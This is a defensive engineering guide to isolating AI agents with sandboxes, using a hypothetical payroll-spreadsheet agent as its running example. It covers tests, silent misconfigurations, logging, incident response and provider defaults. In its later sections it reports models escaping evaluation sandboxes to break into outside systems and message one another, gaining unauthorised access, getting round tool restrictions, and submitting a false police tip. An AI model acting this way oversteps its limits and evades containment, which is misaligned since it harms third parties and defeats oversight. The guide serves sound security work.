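The firm's `submit_report` tool can accept very little from the model. Suppose staff need one figure from each session, a customer's profit for a month. The tool's code could look like this:

```python
def submit_report(args, session):
    if set(args) != {"month", "profit"}:
        raise ValueError("wrong fields")
    if args["month"] not in session.open_months:
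        raise ValueError("month not open")
    if type(args["profit"]) is not int:
        raise ValueError("profit must be a whole number")
    if abs(args["profit"]) > 50_000_000:
        raise ValueError("profit out of range")
    return reports.save_draft(
        customer=session.customer,
        month=args["month"],
        profit=args["profit"],
        request_id=session.id,
    )
```

The model supplies only the month and the profit. The application gets the customer's identity from the login, so a hidden instruction can't change it. If the firm moved this tool to an MCP server, it would have to pass that identity separately because, according to Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, MCP does not automatically send the server the identity of the user who made a request.

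The reporting service also has to enforce some of the rules. It should give the application's token permission to create drafts but not to read, publish or delete reports. It should also accept each `request_id` only once, so a repeated call can't create a second report. These limits also prevent the agent from correcting its own mistake, so the customer has to discard the draft and start a new session.

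Staff can't check every draft, because 2,000 drafts a day would take 33 hours at one minute each. The firm could instead ask each customer to confirm one figure at the end of the session, since the customer probably knows whether the business made a profit. The application has to show the figure from the saved draft, because the model's summary might give a different one. Staff could then review only the drafts that differ unusually from the previous month's. If the firm's rules flagged 2% of drafts, this review would take 40 minutes a day.

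| Wrong action | Result |
|---|---|
| Change another customer's report | Fails, because the application sets the customer and the token can only create drafts |
| Put payroll details in a report | Fails, apart from what fits in one number, because the tool accepts no free text |
| Submit thousands of reports | Each session can create one, so the firm also needs a limit on sessions per customer |
| Report a loss as a profit | Succeeds if the customer confirms it and the change looks normal |
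| Use the wrong column or omit some rows | Succeeds under the same conditions |
| Submit nothing | Succeeds until somebody notices that the report is missing |

A dishonest customer can also upload false accounts, and the agent will accurately report the false figures. For honest customers who use a standard spreadsheet template, the firm could recalculate the profit with its own fixed code in a separate sandbox and reject any draft that doesn't match. That would catch errors such as a reversed sign or a missing row. Customers with unusual spreadsheets would still have to check the final figure themselves.

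## Testing the sandbox and keeping it sound

A broken sandbox usually looks the same as a working one, because ordinary sessions seldom attempt anything the policy forbids. The spreadsheet agent reads its file, answers the customer and posts its draft either way. The firm therefore has to attempt the forbidden actions itself, before launch and after every change, and check that each one fails.

### Turning the policy into tests

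*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 short Python checks for environments that run code from language models. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 test what the code can do to files, eight try to contact outside services, and seven test whether the code can do damage, such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine. Each check returns "accessed", "denied" or "unknown".

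The checks were run on Dyff, an AI-testing platform whose containers use gVisor and have almost no network access. Dyff blocked every outside connection and every damaging action. The checks also printed the container's environment variables, which included keys, and this prompted a review of whether the container needed them. On a research laptop, the outside connections and the forced shutdown all succeeded.

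The scoring counts a check as "denied" whenever it doesn't return the expected result, so a check with a typo makes the sandbox look secure. A developer should avoid this weakness by giving each test a control, which is the same action performed from a place where it should work. For example, the harness reads a marker file from the host to confirm that it exists before code in the sandbox tries to read it. If the control fails, the test result is unknown, and the firm should treat it as a failure.

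The tests also have to run the same way as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, a command the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands and to decline any offer to retry one without the sandbox. The spreadsheet firm can test without a model by having its harness replay a fixed list of tool calls.

Suppose the firm hosts the code itself and opens two test sessions, 4812 and 4813, with invented spreadsheets.

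| Policy | Test from inside a session | Pass | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the session's own files | Read a marker file that the tester has put elsewhere on the host | "No such file" | The marker's text appears in the output |
| Nothing from other sessions | Search each session for the other's marker, then search a new session after both close | No search finds a marker | A search finds one, although both customers would get correct answers |
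| Read-only upload | Write to `/data` and to every folder beneath it | "Read-only file system" each time | The top folder refuses, but a folder beneath it accepts |
| Two approved sites | Contact a test server that the firm owns, through the proxy and directly | Both attempts fail, and the server's log stays empty | The proxy refuses, but the direct connection arrives |
| No other network access | Look up a site's address, then contact the metadata address, the host and the reporting service | All four fail | Connections fail, but the lookup works |
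| No credentials | List the environment variables and search for a dummy key kept with the harness's real ones | Only expected names appear | The dummy key appears |
| 2 GB of memory | Fill 3 GB | The kernel stops the program near 2 GB | The program finishes |
| 100 processes, 1 GB of temporary space | Start 150 idle processes, then write 1.5 GB to `/tmp` | Errors at both limits | Everything succeeds, and other sessions slow down |
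| Two minutes per command | Run a three-minute program that starts a second one | Neither is running after two minutes | The harness reports a timeout, but the second program continues |
| 30 minutes per session | Keep a session busy for 35 minutes | The harness ends it at 30 | Only idle sessions end |

### How a correct setting can do nothing

Several of these silent failures come from settings that look correct to a reviewer. In Kubernetes, a mount marked read-only may contain other mounts that are still writable. For example, a read-only folder, `/mnt`, can have a writable network drive attached inside it (Kubernetes, 2024). Code can't change anything else in `/mnt`, but it can change every file on the drive. The newer `recursiveReadOnly` option fixes this but is off by default so that older set-ups keep working.

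Network rules can fail completely. A Kubernetes network policy has no effect unless the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, has a network plugin that enforces it (Kubernetes, *Network Policies*). Kubernetes accepts the policy anyway. The default version of minikube, a small cluster for a developer's own computer, has no such plugin (minikube, *Network Policy*). A plugin can also have bugs. The Kubernetes project found one in the OVN Kubernetes plugin when it began testing which connections succeeded across a standard set of containers (Kubernetes, 2021).

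Even with a working plugin, a policy that denies everything is guaranteed to block only three common types of traffic. A container can also always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on, so the table includes that machine among the forbidden addresses.

If a container starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected for a while. A firm that creates a separate policy for each session takes that risk with each one, so it is better to create one policy for all sessions in advance. If 1% of sessions started unprotected, the spreadsheet firm would have 20 such sessions a day, and a single test would miss the fault 99 times in 100. Running the network test as the first command in 300 fresh sessions would give a 95% chance of catching it.

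Resource limits also depend on the host. Docker sets none by default, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. Running Docker without administrator rights, known as rootless mode, is a sensible precaution, but Docker's *Tips* explains that rootless Docker ignores memory, processor and process limits if the host lacks certain features. These features are missing if `docker info` lists the "Cgroup Driver" as `none`. Even where they exist, Linux typically lets ordinary accounts set memory and process limits but not processor limits. A developer who switches to rootless mode can therefore lose resource limits without seeing an error.

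The same setting can have opposite effects in two products. In Claude Code, an empty list of allowed sites blocks every site until someone approves it. In Snowflake's coding agent, an empty list allows every site, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. The early bug in Anthropic's standalone sandbox had the same effect. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates that bug as low severity, but it affected exactly the people who had asked for no network access. Testers should therefore always include the strictest configuration, even if nobody plans to use it.

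### When the sandbox fails to start

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents this. Anthropic advises administrators who forbid unsandboxed retries to use it too, since that ban applies only while the sandbox is running. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's page said that Claude Code shows a warning first, which may help a developer at the keyboard but doesn't help when an agent is working overnight. Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting* describes the same fallback in a small company's command-line agent.

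To test this, the developer removes Bubblewrap from a spare machine, starts the agent and asks for a harmless command. The test passes if the agent refuses to start. In a silent failure, the command works and its output looks normal. The spreadsheet firm should test its own harness the same way, by stopping the service that creates microVMs, in case a programmer added a fallback to keep customers happy during faults.

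There is a case for Anthropic's default, which lets Claude Code keep running when the sandbox is unavailable. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code exits on every Windows computer that runs it outside WSL2, so a company with mixed machines would lock out some of its staff. Kubernetes lets the developer choose for each read-only mount. `Enabled` requires full protection, while `IfPossible` accepts less on machines that can't provide it. The design document, *KEP-3857*, lists a "false sense of security" among the risks and adds a status field that reports which protection the container got.

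For the spreadsheet firm, refusing to run code during a sandbox outage is clearly the better choice. The firm starts 250 sessions an hour, so an hour's outage would make 250 customers wait. If the harness ran their code on its own machine instead, any one of those sessions could steal the firm's keys and the other customers' payrolls. The firm can reduce the disruption by keeping the agent loop outside the sandbox, as Anthropic did when it moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine. The agent can then keep talking to the customer and explain the delay, but no code runs until the sandbox is back.

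A sandbox can also fail because the agent no longer starts inside it. This happened to the developers of claude-sandbox, a small open-source project that wraps all of Claude Code in Bubblewrap. According to the project's *The integrity guard*, Claude Code's automatic updater installed a new copy of the program in a folder that the shell searched first, so typing `claude` started the unwrapped copy. Nobody noticed for days. The developers turned off automatic updates and added a check that blocks every prompt unless a variable set by the wrapper is present. The variable proves only that the wrapper started, so a firm copying the idea should also have each session try to read a marker file before it receives the customer's data.

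### Keeping records outside the sandbox

Hostile code can change or delete any log it can write to, and logs stored in a temporary container are lost when the container is deleted. The harness, the proxy and the host should therefore keep the records. Logs from inside the sandbox are still useful for finding ordinary bugs, but an investigator can't rely on them.

| Who records it | What to record |
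|---|---|
| Harness | Customer, session, tool-call identifier and model version, then the command before it runs and the output afterwards |
| Proxy | The site each request named, the address it actually reached, and every refusal |
| Host | Versions of the image and policy, start and end times, and any limit that stopped a program |
| Application | Each report submitted, each approval, and who gave it |

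Logging each command before running it leaves a trace even if the command hangs or crashes the session. Anthropic's sample code does this but keeps only the first 200 characters of output, which is too little to reconstruct a leak. OpenAI recommends logging both the requested site and the actual destination, because a mismatch may mean that traffic is bypassing the allowlist. On Kubernetes, the proxy's log is essential because standard network policies can't record the connections they block.

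If each of the firm's 30,000 daily commands produced 5 KB of records, the logs would total 150 MB a day, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the harder problem, because the logged output may include the payrolls the sandbox is meant to protect. The firm should remove credentials from the logs before storing them, restrict who can read them, and delete them on a schedule.

Podala Narasimha calls a sudden rise in refused tool calls a strong signal of a prompt injection in progress. The firm needs to know its normal refusal rate first, because models also request forbidden actions by mistake. An attack that uses only permitted actions causes no refusals, so Anthropic prefers to scan tool output before the model reads it.

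Investigators can also spread an attack by accident. After the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that channel. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent that reads a firm's security logs can also encounter an attacker's prompt, so it should have no network access or credentials.

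### What endpoint security software cannot see

Companies' endpoint security software can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single process. Administrators who rely on exported logs may learn of a theft only after it is over. Anthropic advises other developers to prepare early for questions about this monitoring gap from customers' security teams.

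The company can regain some visibility in three ways. It can install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that gains administrator rights there can switch it off. It can replace the virtual machine with containers, whose processes are visible from the host but which provide weaker isolation. Or it can monitor the boundary from the host, where every tool call, network request and change to a shared folder is still visible. The third option is best for most agents, because anything that leaves the virtual machine has to cross that boundary. However, it may not satisfy an auditor whose rules require monitoring of every program.

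Podala Narasimha combines gVisor or Kata with a tool that monitors system calls and kills any program that opens a credential file. This combination needs testing before anyone relies on it, because the tool monitors the host's kernel, while code in gVisor or Kata makes its system calls to a different kernel. The tool may therefore never detect that the file was opened. The paper reports no measurements that show whether it does.

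### Patching and retesting

A firm that hosts its own sandboxes has to patch the host's kernel, the hypervisor or gVisor, the images and the proxy. Managed services take over some of this work, but not always the part a customer expects. Podala Narasimha notes that Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services offer a managed sandbox, while Amazon's customers have to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves. The firm's own proxy deserves the most attention because nobody else will find or announce its flaws.

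Snapshots are easy to forget when patching. A snapshot that starts each session with pandas already loaded also contains the guest kernel that was running when the snapshot was taken. If the firm patches the image but not the snapshot, every new session runs the old kernel. Short sessions make the servers themselves simple to patch. The firm can stop sending customers to one server, wait 30 minutes for the last session to end, patch the server, run the tests and return it to service.

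Updates can change what a setting does, so the tests have to run after each update. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a downloaded project could turn unsandboxed retries back on for a user who had turned them off in their own settings. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to an approved site's address even if that address belonged to the user's own machine. Users who tested for either problem could have found it before reading the release notes. The claude-sandbox developers made every update a manual step, which prevents surprises but delays security fixes unless someone has the job of installing them.

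The firm should rerun the refusal tests whenever it changes models, even though a sound sandbox doesn't depend on what the model tries. It should also run the new model on a set of normal spreadsheets and compare the refusals with those under the old model. If the new model attempts many more forbidden connections, it may be trying new routes to its goal. Each new tool or allowlist entry also needs its own test. After the firm approves a site, the tester should try to send dummy data there using an account that the firm didn't issue. This would have caught the flaw in Cowork's proxy.

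### Clearing up, and responding to an incident

Clean-up code often runs only when a session ends normally, which is why Anthropic's self-hosted workers can leave memory files behind after a crash. On Linux, a killed Claude Code session can leave empty, read-only placeholder files that later stop Claude Code from saving settings. So the firm should test the clean-up by killing the harness mid-session, then searching for the virtual machine, its disk, the uploaded spreadsheet and any session tokens. A separate program should delete anything left after the 30-minute limit.

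If the firm suspects an attack, it should first revoke every credential the session could have reached, since a stolen token still works after the sandbox is gone. If the code may have escaped the sandbox, the firm should also revoke the harness's keys. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its containers, cuts off their network and closes their connections to tools. Stopping the containers is essential because, on Kubernetes, a new network policy may not close connections that are already open.

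The firm's rule of deleting everything would also delete evidence it needs. Before it destroys a suspect session, it should save a copy of the disk to a separate, restricted account and set a date for deleting that copy. It can then search the logs for other sessions that used the same file, package or site, and check whether anyone used the revoked credentials from an unfamiliar address.

### A release check for the spreadsheet agent

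| Check | Ready | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The full list passes once, and the file and network tests pass in 300 fresh sessions | One forbidden action succeeds, or any result is unknown |
| Ordinary work | Twenty sample spreadsheets give the right answers | Somebody widened the policy to make one work, and nobody reviewed the change |
| Failed start | With the microVM service stopped, no code runs | Any command returns a result |
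| Versions | The kernel, hypervisor, image, snapshot and proxy are on the approved list | The snapshot is older than the latest security patch |
| Records | A test command and a refused connection both reach the outside log | Either is missing, or a log contains a working key |
| Clean-up | Nothing remains 30 minutes after a forced stop | A later session can find an earlier one's file |
| Emergency stop | One person can end all sessions and revoke the reporting token within five minutes | The old token still works |
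| Changes | A named person has approved each new model, tool and site | The allowlist has an entry that nobody can explain |

The 300 sessions finish in about a minute if each takes ten seconds and 50 run at once. A program can run most of the other checks every night, but a person should rehearse the emergency stop, perhaps once a quarter, because its usual weak point is that only one employee knows how to do it and that employee may be away.

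Some of these signs are also reasons to stop an agent that is already serving customers. If a marker file appears in a live session's output, or the proxy's log lacks a connection that the firewall recorded, the firm should stop accepting sessions before it looks for the cause. A rise in refused requests is weaker evidence, so pausing the affected customer's sessions while somebody reads the log is usually enough.

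## What developers leave undone and who should supply the isolation

A release check is useful only to a firm that has a sandbox. Many developers start from a provider's sample code or default settings. An agent works just as well without isolation, so these developers' protection depends on what the provider has already enabled.

### What the defaults allow

Much of the providers' sample code passes the model's commands straight to the shell on the developer's own machine. Sandbox agents in OpenAI's Agents SDK need a sandbox client, which determines where commands run, but the client OpenAI recommends for a first project also runs them on the developer's own Mac or Linux computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* calls this Unix-local client a "good default for local development", since it needs no other service.

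The word "sandbox" suggests more protection than the documentation describes. The client creates a temporary folder for the agent's files, deletes it after the run, and can run commands under a different user account if the computer allows that. Neither this page nor OpenAI's longer guide to sandbox agents mentions any limit on reading files outside the folder, connecting to the internet or using memory. But the longer guide defines a sandbox as an isolated environment, so a newcomer could easily assume those limits exist.

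Until a test shows otherwise, a developer should assume that a Unix-local command can do whatever the developer's own account can. The developer can test this in a minute by putting a marker file in the home folder and having the agent try to print it.

Moving from Unix-local to Docker takes a small code change. OpenAI's example names an image and sets nothing else, so the developer still has to check whether the container runs as root and whether it can reach the internet. OpenAI says that a client should stop with an error if it can't enforce part of the workspace the developer described, which is a good rule but doesn't help a developer who never asked for a network limit.

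Developers who use hosted services have an advantage because the provider has already built the isolation boundary. In April 2026, the security company Pluto Security examined Anthropic's Managed Agents from inside a running session. The code ran in gVisor, and every attempt to bypass the network proxy failed. The isolation and the proxy's rules were sound, but the default settings used little of their capability.

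| Setting | Quick-start default in April 2026 | What the spreadsheet agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | All eight, including web search and web fetch | The shell and file tools |
| Approval of built-in tools | None | None, because the sandbox limits the damage |
| Network | Unrestricted | `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` |
| Approval of MCP tools | Before every call | No MCP servers at all |

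Open network access is the most serious of these defaults. Running commands without approval is defensible inside a strong sandbox, because people approve nearly everything. But with an open network, one successful prompt injection can send a customer's payroll data to any site the provider hasn't blocked.

Pluto Security tested a public beta and warned that it might change. It found no page devoted to security in the documentation, but Anthropic has since published a security model for self-hosted sandboxes. The defaults may change too, so a developer should choose the network setting explicitly instead of relying on the default.

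Even when a developer explicitly chooses which sites a sandbox can reach, the provider may allow others. When Pluto Security allowed a single site, the proxy's list contained seven. Anthropic had added the other six, including an outside error-reporting service and one of its own test servers, and the settings that the API returned did not show them. A hosted sandbox plausibly needs some such connections to operate, but a firm that has promised its customers a complete list of destinations would unknowingly give them an incomplete one unless it asked the provider for the full list.

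### How many developers use a sandbox

Fewer than 40% of coding-agent users run their agents in a sandbox, according to a small survey by Prasakis. The survey got 80 responses, 68 of them from people who use coding agents.

| Sandbox use | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Those 68 people were not a random sample. Prasakis recruited them through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and forums at Georgia Tech, and he treats the results as anecdotal. Even a random sample of that size would only show that the true share of current users was probably between 28% and 50%. A third of the respondents worked in security, which suggests that the share among ordinary developers is lower. But Claude Code and Codex, the two agents respondents used most, both come with sandboxes, so some respondents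 may have used one without realising it.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, and another nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A warning in a manual is unlikely to reach people who have never considered sandboxing, but a sandbox that is on by default would.

Sandboxing takes effort. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight with recreating their tools and logins inside the sandbox, and seven with sharing files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

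Some of the trouble comes from particular products. Prasakis checked five sandboxes for 23 features related to these complaints. Docker Sandboxes and his own program, SideKernel, each had 19, while the other three had 12. The ranking deserves little weight because he built one of the sandboxes and counted features without measuring how easy they were to use. Still, the gap suggests that better design can remove some of the trouble.

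Convenience can also weaken protection. SideKernel automatically gives the agent write access to the current folder because users expect this from a coding agent. Prasakis accepts that a hostile agent could then destroy everything in that folder.

Pirch and colleagues tested the most popular project from each of four groups of open-source agents. They ran each one in a virtual machine, reset the machine before every attack, and used kernel-level monitoring to check whether the attack succeeded within three attempts.

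None of the four withstood every attack. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant with more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, failed all of them. IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, failed seven. Nanobot has a sandbox that works only on Linux, and its developers leave it off by default to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. The researchers switched it on for the tests, so a default installation of Nanobot has less protection than the version they attacked.

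OpenClaw also had more than 100 CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) within months of its release in November 2025, five of them critical and 41 high-severity. This count is a poor measure of missing isolation because it includes flaws of every kind and researchers look harder at popular projects. Four projects chosen for their popularity also can't establish a rate for agent software in general.

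None of these numbers measures the share of applications built on a model API that run their tools without a sandbox. Providers can't easily measure it either, because they can't see through the API where a client tool runs. A provider could count the customers who use its hosted code execution, but the rest would include both firms that run tools in their own microVMs and people who pasted in the sample code without adding a sandbox.

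A better count would need a random sample of working applications and a way to inspect each one, such as asking its owner to run a marker-file test and report the result. Firms with no sandbox would be the least likely to take part, so even that count would probably overstate how many applications are sandboxed.

### Incidents at the companies that build the models

Inexperience explains some of the missing isolation, but the most experienced companies have had serious failures too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the test environments off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

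OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the escape to a shared service that supplied software packages. The sandboxes could reach this service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but models found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get online and leave messages for one another.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

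An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity that month. When the package service failed in early July, the people leading the response didn't know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The alert that led investigators to the whole intrusion came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection.

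OpenAI had also given the models reasons to keep trying and few restraints. The evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident.

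OpenAI's remedies go beyond fixing the flaws in the package service. It is building more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls so that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It is also automating simulated attacks on its own boundaries, and it now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

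The spreadsheet agent has a package service too. If the firm hosts its own sandboxes, every session can reach one proxy, and that proxy can reach the internet. The firm should assume that an attacker has taken over the proxy and check what the attacker still could not reach. A firewall on a different machine should let the proxy connect only to the two package sites. The proxy's machine should also hold no credentials and have no route to the reporting service.

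Anthropic's most serious incidents had a simpler cause. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told in the evaluations that it was in a simulation without internet access, but no network barrier blocked that access.

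The incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and in August it found a fourth case there, an intrusion from January. That intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic studies this kind of behaviour. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe.

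The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases, so the 21% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Open internet access was the institute's standard practice for such tests, but the institute has since ended it.

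Anthropic's October report concerns less dramatic behaviour in evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
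- It got round the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites, and the company notified each agency.

These cases depended on live access to real websites. A limit inside a fetching tool leaves the network itself open, so nothing else stops a model that finds another route through the tool. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. A test that needs a website can use a copy, so that a false tip submitted there does not reach the police.

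Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of recent evaluations that used its own sandbox tools. It found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources it shouldn't have, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

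In these cases, wrong settings and trusted services caused more of the problems than weak isolation technology. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own investigations, which can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did. But the evidence is consistent with the Claude Cowork case, in which the files left through an approved domain even though the virtual machine's isolation worked.

### Whether the provider should supply the isolation

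People who want providers to take over the isolation argue that providers have more skill, can set safe defaults, and can protect thousands of customers with one piece of work.

The evidence mostly supports the view that providers are more skilled at isolation than most developers. Besides trying to bypass the proxy, Pluto Security tried and failed to reach the cloud metadata service and to use one container's network token from another. Few small firms could build defences like these. The incident at OpenAI took place in its internal research systems, so it is weaker evidence about the sandboxes that OpenAI sells, but it does show that a skilled team can overlook a shared service for weeks.

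A provider's mistake also affects more people. Suppose 1,000 firms build their own sandboxes and one in 20 leaves a serious gap, so 50 firms are exposed. If all 1,000 instead use a provider with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, the expected number exposed is ten, but a flaw would expose all 1,000 at once. Under these assumptions each firm is better off with the provider, though a regulator or an insurer might still worry about so many firms depending on one system.

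The providers' record on defaults is much weaker. OpenAI's hosted shell starts with no network access, but its Agents API starts with an open network, as Anthropic's Managed Agents did in April. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Providers have a reason to avoid strict defaults, which cause the problems that people in Prasakis's survey complained about, and a newcomer whose first program fails may try a competitor. But a default is the one control that reaches people who have never thought about sandboxes. Providers could start every new environment with network access off and print a message naming the site that the code tried to reach, so that the developer would lose only a minute.

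Scale helps with monitoring as well as patching. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which few developers could do. But those were its own records, and searching customers' sessions the same way would mean reading their private work.

Providers can also add safeguards around the model that an API customer may not get. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. A developer who calls the API from their own harness may not get the same reduction. The safeguards in a hosted product can also be unclear. Pluto Security could not establish whether Managed Agents had the classifiers that Claude Code's auto mode uses.

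### Whether the developer should keep control

Developers have the strongest case for supplying the isolation themselves when their data may not leave the firm. A hosted sandbox gives the provider the files, and Pluto Security found that Anthropic's proxy also decrypts everything the sandbox sends out. Anthropic can therefore see the contents, including any key the developer puts in a request. If a contract forbids this access, good isolation by the provider does not make the hosted sandbox acceptable.

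The need to reach internal systems is a weaker reason for developers to host everything themselves, because they can connect a hosted sandbox to a private network or keep the relevant tools in their own application. This need still limits the isolation a provider can promise, because custom tools such as `submit_report` run outside its sandbox. Pluto Security recommends treating the code behind these tools like any service open to the internet and checking every input.

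A firm that wants to be able to switch models has at least as much reason to use a specialist service as to use its own servers, but the services differ in what they support. According to OpenAI, a firm can attach Microsoft Azure storage directly on Daytona, E2B and Runloop, but not on Modal, Cloudflare, Blaxel or Vercel. A developer who expects to switch services should check for such differences before choosing one.

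The best argument for developer control is that the provider doesn't know the application. Anthropic can't tell which of a firm's folders hold payroll records, or that the firm's spreadsheet agent needs access to two package sites and nothing else. A provider could guess from the agent's instructions, but it would have to allow more access than the agent needs or risk blocking legitimate work.

A developer who allows one site, in turn, doesn't know about the six that the provider adds. In the evaluations that reached the internet by mistake, Anthropic and its partner had different ideas of what the environment allowed. Splitting the work between two companies can therefore create gaps that neither would leave if it did all the work itself, unless they write down who controls each connection and somebody tests the result.

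On this evidence, neither side should do the whole job.

| Job | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build and patch the kernel or virtual-machine boundary | Provider or specialist service, unless the data must stay in the firm | It takes rare skill, and one patch protects every customer |
| Set the defaults | Provider | Many users have never considered a sandbox |
| Choose the files, sites and credentials | Developer | The developer knows what the task needs |
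| Control tools that act on other systems | Developer | They run in the developer's application |
| Disclose every built-in connection | Provider | The developer can't see them in the settings |
| Test the finished system | Developer | The faults are often in how the parts fit together |

A provider could also help developers isolate client tools, even though it can't isolate them itself. It could make the first sample in every shell guide start a hardened container, and move the sample that runs commands directly to an appendix. It could also rename clients like Unix-local so that "sandbox" always means some stated limit. Experienced developers could still run commands wherever they liked.

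### What guidance, contracts and the law ask for

Official guidance gives most of this work to the organisations that build and run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide covers approvals, and the US National Security Agency's covers isolating each tool. Both guides are advisory and set no penalties for firms that ignore them. They may still matter after a breach, when a customer asks why the firm left out a precaution that governments had recommended.

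IANS reports that Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The spreadsheet firm should not expect the directive to result in isolation for its own tools, because securing a model company's tests and servers is a different task from isolating the tools of everyone who uses its API.

In their documentation, providers tend to leave the client side to the customer, as Anthropic does in its security model for self-hosted sandboxes. OpenAI refers developers to the documentation of their chosen sandbox service for details of isolation. A firm that combines OpenAI's SDK with a specialist service may therefore have no promise from either supplier about the combination.

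Before signing, the spreadsheet firm should get written answers from the supplier about what separates its sessions from other customers', which destinations the sandbox can reach beyond the firm's own list, how quickly the supplier patches a serious flaw, and how soon it would report a breach. Reporting time matters because a customer can't revoke its keys in response to a breach it doesn't know about, and the agents at OpenAI were active for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing.

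General data security laws can require isolation even if they don't mention sandboxes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. It does not specify a container or a microVM, but a firm that ran strangers' code beside its customers' payroll data with no isolation would have trouble defending that choice.

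The spreadsheet firm keeps that duty even if it hires a provider to host the sandbox. If a European company uploads its payroll, the company will normally be the controller, which decides why and how the data is used. The firm is then the company's processor, and the provider is a further processor working for the firm. Under the regulation, if the provider fails to meet its data-protection obligations, the firm remains fully liable to its customer. Whether the firm can recover the money from the provider depends largely on their contract.
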